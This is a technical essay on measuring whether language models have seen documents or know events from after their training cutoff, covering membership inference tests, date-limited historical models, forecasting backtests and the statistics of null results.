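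The model may also have learned its own cutoff date. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the template that wraps each message to a Llama model contains a line giving December 2023 as the cutoff. That line could lead a model to answer "unknown" to every question about 2024. The sample code in Gao and colleagues' paper sends only the question, so their prompts may not have included the line. But if Meta used the same template in post-training, the model could have learned the date anyway. Asking the same questions with a different cutoff in the template would show how much the line affects the answers.

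Dates in the prompt can make Llama models refuse to answer. *The Date You Didn't Set* reports that giving a small Llama model February 25, 1941 as today's date lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 18.8 percentage points. The drop was only 5.2 points when the researchers asked for a direct answer and compared the probabilities of the answer letters, so most of the loss seems to have come from refusals. Templates for several other model families also state a cutoff, but only the Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy this way.

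In forecasting studies, researchers often tell a model to answer as if it were some past date. Qian and colleagues added this instruction to prediction questions, setting the date to the end of the month before each outcome. GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome 39% of the time without the instruction and 1% with it, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama 3.3's claims fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge slightly more often with the instruction, and its accuracy also barely changed. GPT-5 still chose $55.51 for Intel but now labelled it a prediction, which a backtest would count as a successful forecast.

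Discarding the facts that a model claims to know doesn't solve this, because GPT-5 was also right about most of the facts it didn't claim to know. Its accuracy on those fell to 33% only after the period its answers showed it knew about. Some outcomes follow a trend, so a model can get them right without remembering them. That 33% is a better baseline than 27%, because it measures how often GPT-5 is right when it probably can't remember the answer.

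### Questions about growth, with no option to decline

Another way to avoid the problem is to leave out "unknown". *Reading or Remembering?* gives models only a calendar quarter, such as the third quarter of 2014, and asks whether the first official estimate put annualized US economic growth above or below 2%. The test covers 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. The score is log P(above) − log P(below), and the AUC here measures how well this score separates quarters with growth above 2% from the rest.

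One might expect a model that can't know the answers to have an AUC of 0.5. The study checked this with the date-limited ChronoGPT models, whose Federal Reserve membership scores came up earlier:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, always a version from before the outcome | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, cutoff 2011 | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, cutoff 2024 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 to 14 billion parameters | 0.76 to 0.79 |
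| OLMo 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters | 0.78 and 0.75 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.83 |

The study treats the 2011 version's score of 0.64 as what models can reach without knowing the outcomes. That isn't quite right, because 47 of the 100 outcomes were public before that version's cutoff, and its AUC on the other 53 was 0.59. However, the 2015 and 2019 versions scored 0.66 and 0.70 on outcomes published after their cutoffs, though on only 37 and 21 questions. So the conclusion that chance is the wrong baseline holds, and 0.64 may even be too low.

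A model can score this well if it has a general leaning that happens to fit the data. Suppose it leans towards "above" for one group of years and "below" for another, perhaps because of how often those dates appear near words such as "growth" in its training text. If growth was stronger in the first group, the AUC will exceed 0.5 even though the model has no information about any particular quarter. Twenty-five years contain only a few booms and recessions, so a leaning that fits by chance can affect dozens of questions at once.

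The modern models' AUCs were 0.17 to 0.35 higher than those of the ChronoGPT versions whose training data couldn't have included the answers. The difference remained significant for six of the seven modern models after correction for multiple comparisons. Their AUCs were 0.70 to 0.82 when the study compared each quarter only with the same quarter of other years, which removes any bias towards a particular season.

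Within a single year, the models' AUCs were only 0.53 to 0.62, and none was significantly above chance. The models seem to remember which years were good for the economy, but too few years had mixed results to tell whether they remember individual quarters.

The comparison with the 2024 version of ChronoGPT is less clear. That version's training period covers 99 of the 100 outcomes, yet its AUC was 0.64. The modern models scored 0.02 to 0.19 higher, but none of these differences was statistically significant after the correction. The smallest Qwen2.5, the one modern model of about the same size, scored 0.02 higher. Part of the modern models' advantage over the earlier ChronoGPT versions may therefore come from their size and broader training, which could help them predict outcomes as well as recall them.

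A similar test, on whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered its interest rate target on a given date, failed altogether. DatedGPT models that predated the answers had an AUC of 0.79 on 31 rate changes, and the study couldn't identify the pattern behind that score. Modern models scored between 0.64 and 0.95. Date-only questions need a separate baseline for each subject, and some baselines are too high for the question to be useful.

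*Reading or Remembering?* also tested whether this memory affected real forecasts. It used each model's reading of Fed documents as an input to estimates of current growth. Models with later training data produced forecast errors between 0.9% larger and 3.4% smaller than those from the ChronoGPT versions that couldn't know the outcomes. The test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9% or more, so it doesn't settle whether the memory found with the date-only questions helped the forecasts.

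### Events after the cutoff of a date-limited model

An auditor can ask a date-limited model about events decades after its cutoff, which gives far more material than the few months between a commercial model's cutoff and the present. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how surprising each was to talkie, their model trained on text from before 1931. Average surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

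*A Language Model from 1913* applies the same idea to TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Its makers collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They put each description and its year after a short introductory question, and computed

bits per byte = (−Σ log p) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

The sum covers the tokens of the description and the year, but not the introduction. Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits, and dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes models with different tokenizers comparable. A 100-byte description with log-probabilities that sum to −83.2 scores 83.2/69.3, or 1.2 bits per byte. The score is average loss in different units, so a higher score means a less familiar text.

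| Model | Cutoff | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, base version | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Talkie, base version | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

TypewriterLM and the other historical models had higher surprisal on descriptions of events from around their cutoffs onwards. Llama 3.1's surprisal curve stayed almost flat across the centuries, so descriptions of modern events aren't inherently harder to predict. (Its rise after 2023 is based on only 38 events.) This is good evidence that the historical models' training data lacks most writing about the later period.

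The averages are nearly useless for detecting individual leaks. If one in a hundred later events became as familiar to TypewriterLM as the earlier ones, its average after the cutoff would fall from 1.604 to about 1.600. A larger rise also doesn't mean that a model has less leakage, since talkie has a higher ratio than TypewriterLM but definitely knows about events after 1930.

In an example from Levine and colleagues, talkie was asked who was president in 1936 and what important laws he signed. It named Franklin D. Roosevelt, dated his presidency from 1933 to 1937, and listed a National Recovery Act, an Agricultural Adjustment Act and an Emergency Banking Act. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so talkie could have guessed his name, but it could not have guessed the laws, even though it got two of their dates wrong. The developers blame imperfect filtering of the training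 text, and The Decoder reports that information about the United Nations also got through.

To look for such leaks systematically, TypewriterLM's makers turned their events into questions. They described each event, asked whether the model knew about it, and asked for an explanation and the year. They removed descriptions that contained a year, then kept only the 1,744 events that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could explain and date correctly. Gemini also graded the answers. A strict pass required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while a relaxed pass required only the extra information.

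| Model | Before the cutoff, strict | Before the cutoff, relaxed | After the cutoff, strict | After the cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base version | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base version | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
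| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures for events after the cutoff represent very few answers. TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one out of 1,168, and talkie's 0.9% is about nine out of 1,025. Some of the relaxed passes could be lucky guesses, because the question already describes the event and a model might add a plausible detail that happens to be true.

The test can also miss real knowledge. Talkie's chat version had no strict passes after 1930, even though its answer about Roosevelt shows knowledge of the New Deal. In an earlier run of the event test, talkie correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933 but wrongly attributed it to a bill creating a national economic council. A strict marker would fail that answer, although the correct year suggests a leak.

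Training a model to answer questions can also change its score greatly. Talkie's strict score on events before 1931 rose from 2.9% in the base version to 34.5% in the chat version. Post-training may have taught it some of these facts, since the material included old encyclopedias, but much of the knowledge was probably already in the base version, which had little practice in answering questions. Low recall of later events is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen later documents unless it can recall earlier events, and TimeCapsuleLLM's clean record shows very little.

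Llama 3.3 may answer "unknown" even when it has the information, because the event is dated after its cutoff. Talkie is unlikely to withhold answers for this reason. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes David Duvenaud, one of talkie's makers, as saying that talkie has no system prompt and that such models can't yet work out their own cutoff date.

TypewriterLM's makers traced two of its leaks to probable sources. The model dated the proclamation of the Czechoslovak republic to November 1918, and the corpus contained a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that mentioned the republic's October 1918 declaration. An earlier version showed knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the corpus contained a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* that discussed it.

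The corpus comes mostly from Harvard Library's digitized books, and both volumes had passed the date filter because it used each item's main catalogue date. For an ordinary book this is the year of printing, but for a journal it can be the year the series began. *Mineral Resources* started in 1882 and the House journal in 1789, so the filter treated any later volume catalogued this way as a text from before 1913.

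In the Czechoslovak case, the model gave the date as November 27, while the source has October 18, and the model may have learned about the republic somewhere else. Its makers haven't found a source for a third leak, the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. But a few wrong answers revealed a fault that could affect every long-running series in the library. The average surprise scores would not have revealed it.

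### Estimating leakage from forecast errors

A model may know about later events without using that knowledge in its forecasts, or use faint memories that no direct question would reveal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, therefore try to measure how much leakage improves the forecasts themselves. They score a forecast against the crowd's forecast at the time, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites:

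s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²

Here c is the crowd's probability, P is the model's, and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the crowd gave 0.6, the model gave 0.8 and the event happened, s is 0.16 − 0.04, or 0.12. A positive score means the model beat the crowd.

Auditors commonly compare a model's scores from before and after its cutoff and treat a drop as a sign of leakage. To test this, Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none could have trained on the answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier half of these questions, by 0.044 to 0.061. A model's background knowledge is more current for the months just after its cutoff, and this alone can produce a gap that looks like leakage.

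Collecting more questions doesn't show how much leakage lowered a model's error, because the scores already include the effect of any leakage. Suppose the model's average squared error before the cutoff is 0.15. Without leakage, it could have been anywhere from 0.15 to the maximum of 1, so leakage could have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.85. To narrow that range, an auditor needs outside information, such as a sharp jump at a known cutoff or a second model that is free of leakage. Economists' methods use the same two kinds of comparison for membership scores, with similar assumptions.

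Even a partial memory can improve scores a great deal. Zhang and Stadie model a contaminated forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

where H is the honest forecast and w is the weight on the leaked outcome. Squaring the remaining error shows that leakage reduces it by (H − Y)² × w(2 − w). Suppose the honest forecast is 0.4 and the event happens, an error of 0.36. With w at 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.7 and the error 0.09. Half of the leaked information has removed three quarters of the error. The formula also implies that leakage matters most on questions where the honest forecast would have been badly wrong.

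To check their methods, they trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens, including invented news documents about real forecasting questions. One copy's documents included the outcomes, which were removed from the other copy's documents. They varied the number of documents per question from 0 to 64. With none, the two copies forecast equally well. One document with the outcome reduced the squared error by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. At 64 documents, the reduction was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest.

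An auditor who knew only the cutoff would have found a jump of 0.052 for the contaminated copy and 0.012 for the clean one. The true average benefit on the contaminated questions was only 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the contaminated copy also predicted "no" too readily on later questions, which worsened its scores after the cutoff. A jump can therefore reveal leakage but overstate how much it helped.

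Among commercial models, GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared its forecasts with ones that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 had made before the outcomes were known, so those earlier forecasts couldn't contain leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger before its December 2025 cutoff than after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), but this estimate relies on only 60 questions from one side of the cutoff. When they compared GPT-5.5 with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 instead, its advantage was 0.034 larger before the cutoff, which was not significant.

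That second comparison also found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.4 at their own cutoffs. However, the smallest jump it could reliably detect ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model and date. The contaminated Qwen copy, whose training text stated the answers to hundreds of questions, had a jump of 0.052, so the comparison could easily have missed leakage on that scale.

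## What a null result shows about absence

A comparison that could miss a model trained on hundreds of leaked answers can't rule out leakage by finding none. A null result is any outcome with no sign of membership or knowledge. A document may score low, a group of suspect documents may score no higher than documents the model can't have seen, or a model may fail to name a later event. The argument from such a result to ignorance goes like this:

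1. The test found no sign of exposure in a sample of later documents.
2. If the model had trained on those documents, the test would have detected it.
3. The sample represents all the later documents that could have leaked.
4. Therefore, the model has seen no later documents.
5. A model can learn about later events only from documents of the kind tested.
6. Therefore, the model knows nothing about later events.

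Someone checking a benchmark for contamination only needs to show that the model has not seen the questions, but someone running a forecasting study also needs to show that the model doesn't know the outcomes.

### A negative result for one document

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model trained on a particular report dated after its cutoff. The auditor's test flags 10% of members and 5% of non-members. This is a realistic test for ordinary pretraining text, on which zlib caught 13% of members at the same false positive rate. The test does not flag the report. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the report is a member is now

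(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.94 ≈ 19%

A negative result is weak evidence that the model has not seen a document when the test comes back negative for 90% of members (documents in the training data) and 95% of non-members. If the chance of membership was 20% before the test, a negative result lowers it only to 0.18 / 0.94, or about 19%. If the test caught 95% of members at the same false positive rate, a negative result would lower the chance to 0.01 / 0.77, or about 1.3%.

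Tests get closer to that standard when the training data contains many copies of a text. Banaei and colleagues added some scientific papers to the training data several times and measured how many their near-ideal reference model could detect at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column applies Bayes' rule to the same 20% suspicion:

| Copies in the training data | Papers detected | Chance of membership after a negative |
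|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 19% |
| 2 | 14% | 18% |
| 4 | 41% | 13% |
| 8 | 79% | 5% |

These rates are rough because the repeated papers came to only about 100 pairs at each level. An auditor would also need to know how many copies a leak would have involved. A negative result is fairly good evidence against eight copies of a wire story, but almost no evidence against a single copy of an obscure report.

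Testing only the finished chat version of a model makes less difference. After Banaei and colleagues put their models through the developer's full post-training, 89% of the average effect of training on a document remained.

Some methods test a whole pool of documents and flag the ones that look like members. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes controlling the false identification rate, the expected share of flagged documents that are not members. This protects developers from false accusations, but the list can be empty even when the pool contains many members. Banaei and colleagues tried a similar procedure with a 5% limit on that rate. With the plain difference between the two models' scores, it flagged no members, even in pools where half the documents were members. A refined score that allowed for the noise in each document flagged an average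 of 54 out of 4,832.

The chance of detecting leaked text also depends on the form in which it leaked. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned a Pythia model many times on news articles, randomly including or excluding each target article each time. They set the threshold for average loss so that the test flagged 5% of articles when the training data contained neither the article nor a near-copy. When the data contained near-copies but not the article itself, this test flagged 88% of articles in one set of runs and 98% in another. When it contained paraphrases instead of near-copies, the test flagged 10%.

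A negative result from this test would therefore be strong evidence that the model had seen neither the original document nor a near-copy. For paraphrases, the test has the same rates as in the worked example, flagging 10% of documents the model has seen in paraphrase and 5% of those it hasn't, so a negative result would lower a 20% suspicion only to 19%. Even the result for near-copies may not apply to pretraining, because fine-tuning on a small collection leaves a much stronger trace than one appearance among trillions of tokens.

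### Null results from many documents

An auditor can also compare the average score of many suspect documents, dated between the reported cutoff and the model's release, with that of documents written after the release. The number needed depends on how well the score separates members from non-members. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.54 means that the averages differ by

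d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.54) ≈ 0.142 standard deviations

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on the standard bell curve. To detect a difference of d 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 780 documents

That assumes the model trained on every suspect document. If it trained on only 5% of them, the difference between the averages shrinks to 5% of 0.142, or about 0.007. Because n depends on the square of the difference, the auditor needs 400 times as many documents:

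| Share of suspects that leaked | Documents per group, AUC 0.54 | Documents per group, AUC 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 780 | 150 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 610 |
| 20% | 19,000 | 3,800 |
| 5% | 311,000 | 61,000 |
| 1% | 7.8 million | 1.5 million |

The AUC of 0.54 comes from Min-K% on Federal Reserve documents of the same type and year, and the 0.59 comes from zlib on pretraining text. The Fed publishes about 16 documents a year, so it would take almost 50 years to publish 780. About 33 documents lie within two years of a cutoff. With that many in each group, an AUC of 0.54 would produce a significant result only 9% of the time, even if every suspect document had leaked. A null result would be 91% likely if all of them had leaked and 95% likely if none had, so it would be about as uninformative as the negative result for a single report.

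A close reference model greatly reduces the number of matched pairs needed, but detecting a partial leak still takes many. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs with their near-ideal reference model, but would have needed roughly 5,000 if the tested model had trained on only 5% of the suspect documents.

Larger samples reduce random noise, but they don't reduce the date confound. The observed difference has three parts:

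difference = effect of date + (share leaked × effect of training) + noise

With n documents per group, the noise is typically √(2/n) standard deviations, so it falls from 0.05 with 780 documents to 0.0025 with 311,000. The other two parts stay the same. Suppose the controls score 0.1 standard deviations lower than the suspects only because they are newer. With 311,000 documents per group, the test would almost certainly come out positive even if there was no leak.

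The effect of date can also hide a leak. Date-limited models often gave higher scores to Fed documents from after their cutoffs, which they can't have seen, than to earlier ones. If newer controls scored 0.1 higher because of their date, a complete leak would produce a difference of only 0.042, and the auditor would need about 8,900 documents per group instead of 780. With a 5% leak, the suspects would score clearly below the controls, and testing more documents would only make the auditor more confident that nothing had leaked.

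### Leaks outside the sample

Even a perfect test can find only the leaked documents in its sample. If one in every thousand post-cutoff documents leaked, a random sample of 500 would contain none of them about 61% of the time. The auditor would need to sample about 3,000 documents for a 95% chance of including at least one that leaked. If the test detects only 10% of members, the auditor would need about 30,000 documents for the same chance of detecting one, ignoring false positives.

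Auditors rarely have a random sample of everything that could have leaked. They usually choose one source, and the text from different sources can end at different dates in the training data. For example, the Fed text in the first stage of OLMo 2's training data ends in November 2022. An auditor who tested only the Fed's documents from 2023 could correctly find that the model had not seen them, but wrongly conclude that it had seen nothing from 2023.

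Choosing documents by date creates a further problem, because many leaks come from wrong dates. TypewriterLM's corpus contained later volumes of journals that the catalogue dated by the year each series began. An auditor who used the same catalogue to choose documents from after 1913 would leave those volumes out of the suspect group and might put them among the earlier documents. Later introductions to old books and later comments on old web pages would be missed in the same way. A sample of correctly dated documents therefore leaves out some of the most likely leaks.

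### From unseen documents to unknown events

A model can learn about an event without training on the document being tested, so step 5 of the argument often fails. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which authors offered ChatGPT's summary of a book as evidence that OpenAI had trained on the book. The model could have produced that summary from the book's Wikipedia page.

A correct answer doesn't always mean that the training data contained the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts stored in a model from facts the model can state, and it includes a category for answers that a model reaches only by reasoning from other facts. If those other facts come from before the cutoff, this is legitimate forecasting. The study also describes stored facts that a model can recall only after reasoning, and others that it can't recall even then. A quick question can therefore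 miss knowledge that the model would use in a longer forecast.

Asking about events at least tests knowledge directly and allows a numerical bound. Talkie's chat version met the strict rule for 34.5% of earlier events and for none of 1,025 later ones. If its true success rate on later events were h, the chance of no successes would be (1 − h)¹⁰²⁵. That chance is 5% when h is about 0.29%, so higher rates are unlikely.

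The next step is to assume that talkie recalls leaked events as readily as earlier ones, so that h is 34.5% of the share that leaked. The largest plausible share is then

0.29% / 0.345 ≈ 0.85%

or about nine of the 1,025 events. The same calculation gives very different bounds for the other models in *A Language Model from 1913* that had no strict passes on later events:

| Model | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | Largest plausible share leaked |
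|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 0 of 1,025 | 0.85% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 5.6% | 0 of 1,246 | 4.3% |
| Talkie, base version | 2.9% | 0 of 1,025 | 10% |
| TypewriterLM, base version | 0.9% | 0 of 1,168 | 29% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0 of 1,350 | No bound |

The two versions of talkie share the same pretraining, but the bound is 12 times higher for the base version because it is much worse at answering questions. The bound also depends on the marking rule. Under the relaxed rule, the chat version received passing marks on about nine later events and 53.3% of earlier ones, which gives a bound of about 2.9%.

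The assumption that talkie recalls leaked events as readily as earlier ones is doubtful, because models recall facts better when their training data mentions them more often. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined an OLMo model after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of recalling it correctly. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on trivia questions with about ten relevant training documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. The researchers also deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a model. Accuracy fell most on questions that had had many relevant documents, so the documents caused at least part of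 the higher accuracy.

The Battle of Waterloo appears in many books from before 1931, but a leaked event might appear in only one misdated volume. If talkie recalled leaked events a tenth as readily as earlier ones, the bound would rise from 0.85% to 8.5%. Part of the 34.5% may also come from leaked text, since the model could have learned about an old event from a modern account of it. Leaks also come in clusters, because one volume of a yearbook can reveal dozens of events from the same year. The 1,025 events therefore provide less independent evidence than the calculation assumes.

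The choice of events partly offsets this. The test kept only events that Gemini, a modern model, could explain and date correctly, and these are mostly well known. A large leak of later text would probably have mentioned them often. The test is much less able to detect a leak about an obscure subject.

A model can also fail to state a fact that it could recognize. *Inside-Out* (2025) found questions for which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong one but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. On an average of 7.2% of questions, a model ranked the answer this way but was extremely unlikely to generate it. Comparing the probabilities of several possible answers should therefore reveal more than asking for an explanation and a year.

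Talkie had no strict passes on later events, yet one of its answers included information about Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. Levine and colleagues' caption attributes that answer to the released model with 13 billion parameters, but their text attributes it to an earlier one with 7 billion. They also report that the released model can give information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The test therefore found no strict evidence of events after 1930 in a model that contains information about them, whichever version answered the question about Roosevelt.

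### Why a positive result can't prove training either

Zhang, Das and colleagues make the converse argument, that a positive membership result can't prove that a developer trained on a document. They are concerned with copyright disputes, in which the owner of a text has to convince a judge. The owner must show that the test rarely accuses a developer wrongly, and Zhang, Das and colleagues define that rate precisely. Imagine that a developer collects a dataset D containing the document x, then tosses a coin to decide whether to remove x before training. The relevant error rate is

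false positive rate = P(test flags x | model trained on D without x)

The document is fixed, and the probability is taken over all the models that training without the document might have produced. Estimating this probability takes many such models. An outsider has only one model, doesn't know the training set D, and could not afford to repeat the training.

The test's false positive rate for a document x is how often it flags x in models trained without x. Owners usually measure how often it flags other unseen documents instead. In an example from Zhang, Das and colleagues, half of all possible training runs without x produce a model with a loss of 0 on x, and the other half produce a loss of 1. The loss on every other unseen document is 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 never flags those other documents, so the owner reports a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate for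 x is 50%.

This extreme example shows what is logically possible, but not how often it happens. Banaei and colleagues measured the variation between two models whose developer had trained them on the same data in different random orders. The difference in a document's average log-probability had a standard deviation of 0.0075 per token, while training on a document once added 0.022. Chance variation between runs is therefore fairly small for this model, and differences between documents matter much more.

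To interpret a null result, an auditor needs to know how often the test would flag a document if the developer had trained on it. Estimating that rate requires many models trained with the document.

Zhang, Das and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that avoid the need to retrain:

- **Random markers.** These are the planted strings described earlier, for which the publisher can calculate the false positive rate.
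- **Watermarks.** The publisher uses software to write text that slightly favours a secret "green" list of words. A model trained on enough of this text also comes to favour those words, and the publisher can calculate how unlikely that would be by chance.
- **Extraction.** The owner finds a prompt that makes the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word.

For extraction, they estimate that the false positive rate is at most about

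(number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations)

"1 2 3 4" has only one plausible continuation, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model has seen the text. The opening of a news article can continue in very many ways. If a data owner tried 100 prompts and there were a billion plausible continuations, the false positive rate would be one in ten million. This calculation assumes that all the continuations are about equally likely, and Zhang, Das and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can count them exactly.

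Even extraction doesn't prove that a particular document was in the corpus. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes recite a text without having trained on an exact copy. Liu, Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with membership scores. At a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, their strongest test wrongly flagged 99.7% of absent articles that had near-copies in the training data. They point out that even unlimited retraining would not solve this if the auditor trained the comparison models without any near-copies. They recommend reporting exposure to the family of similar texts, which they could detect with an AUC of 0.98, and giving no verdict on the exact document when near-copies are possible.

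Developers may also be able to dispute a correct accusation that they trained a model on a document. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines how they could do this by showing that training on data without the document could have produced the same model.

The distinction between a document and its copies matters less for checking a cutoff than for a copyright case. If a model reproduces a long passage from an article published after its cutoff, the developer almost certainly trained it on text from after that date, whether the original or a copy.

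All three remedies limit false positives but not how often a real leak goes undetected. Models rarely memorize a marker that appears only a few times, so an ordinary rank is weak evidence of absence. Zhang, Das and colleagues report that watermark detection works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. For a 4-trillion-token corpus like OLMo 2's, 5% is 200 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper publishes. Failed extraction is also weak evidence, because models can't recite most of the text they train on.

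### What does support absence

The best evidence that a model hasn't seen a document comes from how and when the developer trained the model. A model can't have trained on a document written after the developer fixed the model's parameters, and this conclusion requires no assumption about membership scores.

A document can be written long after the information in it became public. A company's annual report may come out in March, although the company announced its main results in January. A journal article may have been online as a preprint for a year. The Fed copies whole sentences from its earlier statements. For a forecasting study, the outcome itself should have been unknown when the developer fixed the model's parameters. The researcher also has to make sure that the model can't get the answer from a web search or its system prompt.

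A corpus limited to text from before a chosen date can support a claim of absence over a much longer period, if the dates are right and no later material enters during processing. Levine and colleagues warn that modern AI systems for transcribing scanned pages, though more accurate than older software, tend to insert modern facts into the text. A page correctly dated to 1890 could then contain information from a century later, and checking the catalogue would not reveal it.

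Post-training can also introduce information from after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, then fine-tuned talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this introduces modern influence, and after post-training an earlier version answered in the style of online lists. TypewriterLM's makers used stricter controls. Their post-training answers could contain only words from an old source passage and a short list of function words, and any number also had to appear in the passage. This makes it hard for the answers to introduce a later name or date. However, a modern model wrote the first 1,000 questions, which people then checked.

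A searchable training corpus lets an auditor look for a document instead of inferring its absence. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for passages of 40 or more consecutive words from the documents they planned to use as unseen text. They replaced 156 documents that overlapped with the training data. Their search covered mid-training as well as pretraining data, unlike the search for Fed documents in *Reading or Remembering?*, but it could still have missed paraphrases and shorter quotations.

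An auditor must also trust that the published corpus is the one the developer used. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes that the developer keep a cryptographic record of each training step that can be added to but not altered. Outsiders could use it to check whether a given sample was in the training data and whether the developer had made any undeclared updates. Running all the checks requires the developer to release the training data as well as the model. The record could show that a particular announcement was not in the training data, but the model could still have learned the news from an article in the declared data that reported it in other words.
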